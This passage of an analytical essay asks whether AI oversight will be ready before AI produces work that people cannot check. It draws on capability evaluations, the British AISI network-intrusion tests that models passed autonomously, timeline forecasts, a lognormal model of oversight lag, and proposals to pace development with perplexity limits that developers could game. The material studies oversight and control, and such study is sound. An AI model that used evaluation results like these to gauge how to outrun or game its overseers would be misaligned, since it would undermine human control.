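Other evidence is consistent with Naam's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI has also found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, but it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

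Two of METR's new tasks resemble oversight. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are consistent with the wide gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between verifiable and open-ended work.

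### The British hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a narrower test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network by itself. One of its test networks requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to gentic.news. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them. An early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10.

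By December AISI had a much harder network, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had passed a security review and that its builders had not planted any way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

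A real break-in would be harder, because in this test AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The tests also can't provide a doubling time, because each network is a single task of unknown difficulty. AISI tried only three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show when a model could first have beaten it.

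AISI's results show how quickly overseers can run out of tests. Eight months after a model first got through the small network, the best model was getting through the hardest one, Zero Energy, every time, so AISI will need a harder network to measure how much better the next model is.

### When AI outruns its checkers

Oversight is ready in time if the absorption lag, L, is shorter than T. T is the time, from the same starting date, until AI routinely does important work that competent people cannot check well enough to catch serious faults, even with the best tools they have by then. A bank would have reached that point if an AI redesigned its risk model and neither the bank's staff nor its supervisor could tell whether the new model was sound.

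Forecasters usually predict when AI will outperform people, which is an imperfect substitute for predicting whether oversight will keep pace. AI can be better than every expert at something and still produce work that is easy to check, such as a proof in Lean. It can also be worse than the experts but produce far more than they have time to read.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the forecaster among them who expected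 the AI researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so outsiders can't check METR's estimate.

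Lifland and colleagues tried several forecasting methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. Some of the methods share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

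The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Yet in August 2026 even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. Their forecasts also change quickly. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo's median date for replacing human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

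Others expect a longer wait. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. AI's weaker results on everyday work are a reason to take the later dates seriously.

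### The chance of being ready in time

For simplicity, start the clock at the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Suppose at first that L follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 12 years and a spread (σ) of 0.6. Overseers then have five years until the start of 2028, and the chance that they are ready is

P(L ≤ 5) = Φ(ln(5/12)/0.6) = Φ(−1.46) ≈ 7%

They have 17 years until the start of 2040, which gives them a 72% chance. If help from AI halves the median from 12 years to six, the chance for 2028 rises to 38%.

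The base rate from the historical cases is longer. The median is 15 years to common standards and at least 34 years to routine competence (or 19 on the lenient count), with a spread of 0.7. The table gives the chance that overseers will have reached each stage by the start of 2028, 2030 and 2040.

| Assumption about L | Median in years | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 12 | 7% | 18% | 72% |
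| First example, halved by AI | 6 | 38% | 60% | 96% |
| Common standards | 15 | 6% | 14% | 57% |
| Common standards, halved by AI | 7.5 | 28% | 46% | 88% |
| Routine competence | 34 | 0.3% | 1% | 16% |
| Routine competence, halved by AI | 17 | 4% | 10% | 50% |
| Routine competence, lenient count | 19 | 3% | 8% | 44% |
| Routine competence, lenient count, halved by AI | 9.5 | 18% | 33% | 80% |

The date when AI passes the threshold matters most. Moving it from 2028 to 2040 raises the chance of common standards by 51 percentage points, from 6% to 57%. Halving the lag adds 22 points for 2028 and 31 for 2040. Which stage counts as ready matters almost as much as the date. Requiring routine competence instead of common standards lowers the 2040 figure by 41 points. The spread matters less. Varying it from 0.4 to 1.0 leaves the chance of common standards by 2040 between 55% and 62%, although the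 chance for 2028 ranges from 0.3% to 14%.

If the threshold comes in 2028, oversight probably won't be ready under any of these assumptions. For a 90% chance of common standards by then, the median lag would have to be about two years. The lag was that short only for aviation and the year 2000 problem, and in both cases the overseers had a head start.

The figures for common standards describe places without binding rules, such as the United States, because the EU has arguably reached this stage already.

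Elsewhere, even the low figures for 2028 are somewhat too high, because almost four of the five years have passed and overseers are still not ready. In the first example with the halved median, they had a 25% chance of being ready by the end of 2026. Excluding the cases in which they would have been ready by then lowers the chance for 2028 from 38% to (38 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 17%. The same correction lowers the original 7% to 4% but hardly affects the figures for 2040. Halving the whole lag is also optimistic, since AI tools were too weak to save overseers much time in the first few years.

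Few people are certain about T. Someone who gave equal weight to 2028, 2030 and 2040 as values of T would average the three columns and get a 26% chance that common standards arrive in time and a 6% chance that routine competence does. If AI halved the lags, the chances would rise to 54% and 21%.

These calculations treat L and T as independent, though they probably are not. Rapid progress in AI brings the threshold closer but also gives overseers better tools, which could shorten L and also delay T by letting people check more advanced work. But a new kind of AI could force overseers to start learning again, as DNA mixtures forced crime laboratories to do. If that learning restarted in 2026, the chance of common standards by 2040 would fall from 57% to 46%.

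### If organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital, for instance, may need new procedures, new insurance and different staff habits before it lets an AI run a ward. If they are right, T is later than the capability forecasts suggest, because the threshold depends on what AI actually does.

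A five-year delay, from 2028 to 2033, would raise the chance of common standards in time from 6% to 28%. Halving the median lag would have the same effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the time available to that lag.

The argument is weaker inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The developers' own reviewers may therefore be the first people to encounter work they can't check, and slow adoption elsewhere won't give them more time.

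Criminals do not have to wait for their victims to reorganise, either. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Slowing capability down

Overseers would also have more time if developers slowed down. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The Next Web reported that on November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

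The proposal would tie T to L by having developers wait at each limit until the safeguards were ready, so nobody would need to forecast how long that takes. In principle, oversight would then always keep pace with AI. But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and doing so reliably requires routine competence, the stage that took longest in the historical cases. Without competent judges, a developer could pass a limit with safeguards that only looked adequate.

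The limits also need a metric, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next two words in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given four words equal probability each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that no model may go below until its developer has shown adequate safeguards.

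Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's perplexity figures and offers to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A developer that had reached the limit could use its computers for reinforcement learning instead of text prediction, and its model might become much better at research or hacking while its perplexity stayed the same.

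Governments have already had this problem with training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Reasoning models weakened this and other thresholds tied to initial training. A limit that combined perplexity with other measures, such as time horizons and hacking tests, would be harder to get around, but companies might take longer to agree on it.

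OpenAI's own figures show how easily computing power can shift from restricted models to others. On August 7, the company tightened the rules for work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing used for Astra fell by 59.2%, while computing used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. This was one week at one company, but it suggests that an agreement covering only certain models would slow AI as a whole much less than it slowed those models.

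A slowdown also achieves more if it starts long before the threshold. If AI would otherwise pass the threshold at the start of 2028, about 13 months away, halving the pace of progress from now on would delay it only until early 2029 and raise the chance of common standards in time from 6% to 10%. If AI would otherwise pass it in 2040, the same slowdown would delay it until 2053 and raise the chance from 57% to 84%. For an even chance of common standards in time, developers facing a threshold in 2028 would have to delay it until 2038, or until mid-2030 if AI tools halved the lag.

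A pause that covered only the leading companies would not last that long. Others would catch up in about half a year, going by AISI's estimate of how far downloadable models trail the leading ones at hacking. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could also bind the developers who are catching up.
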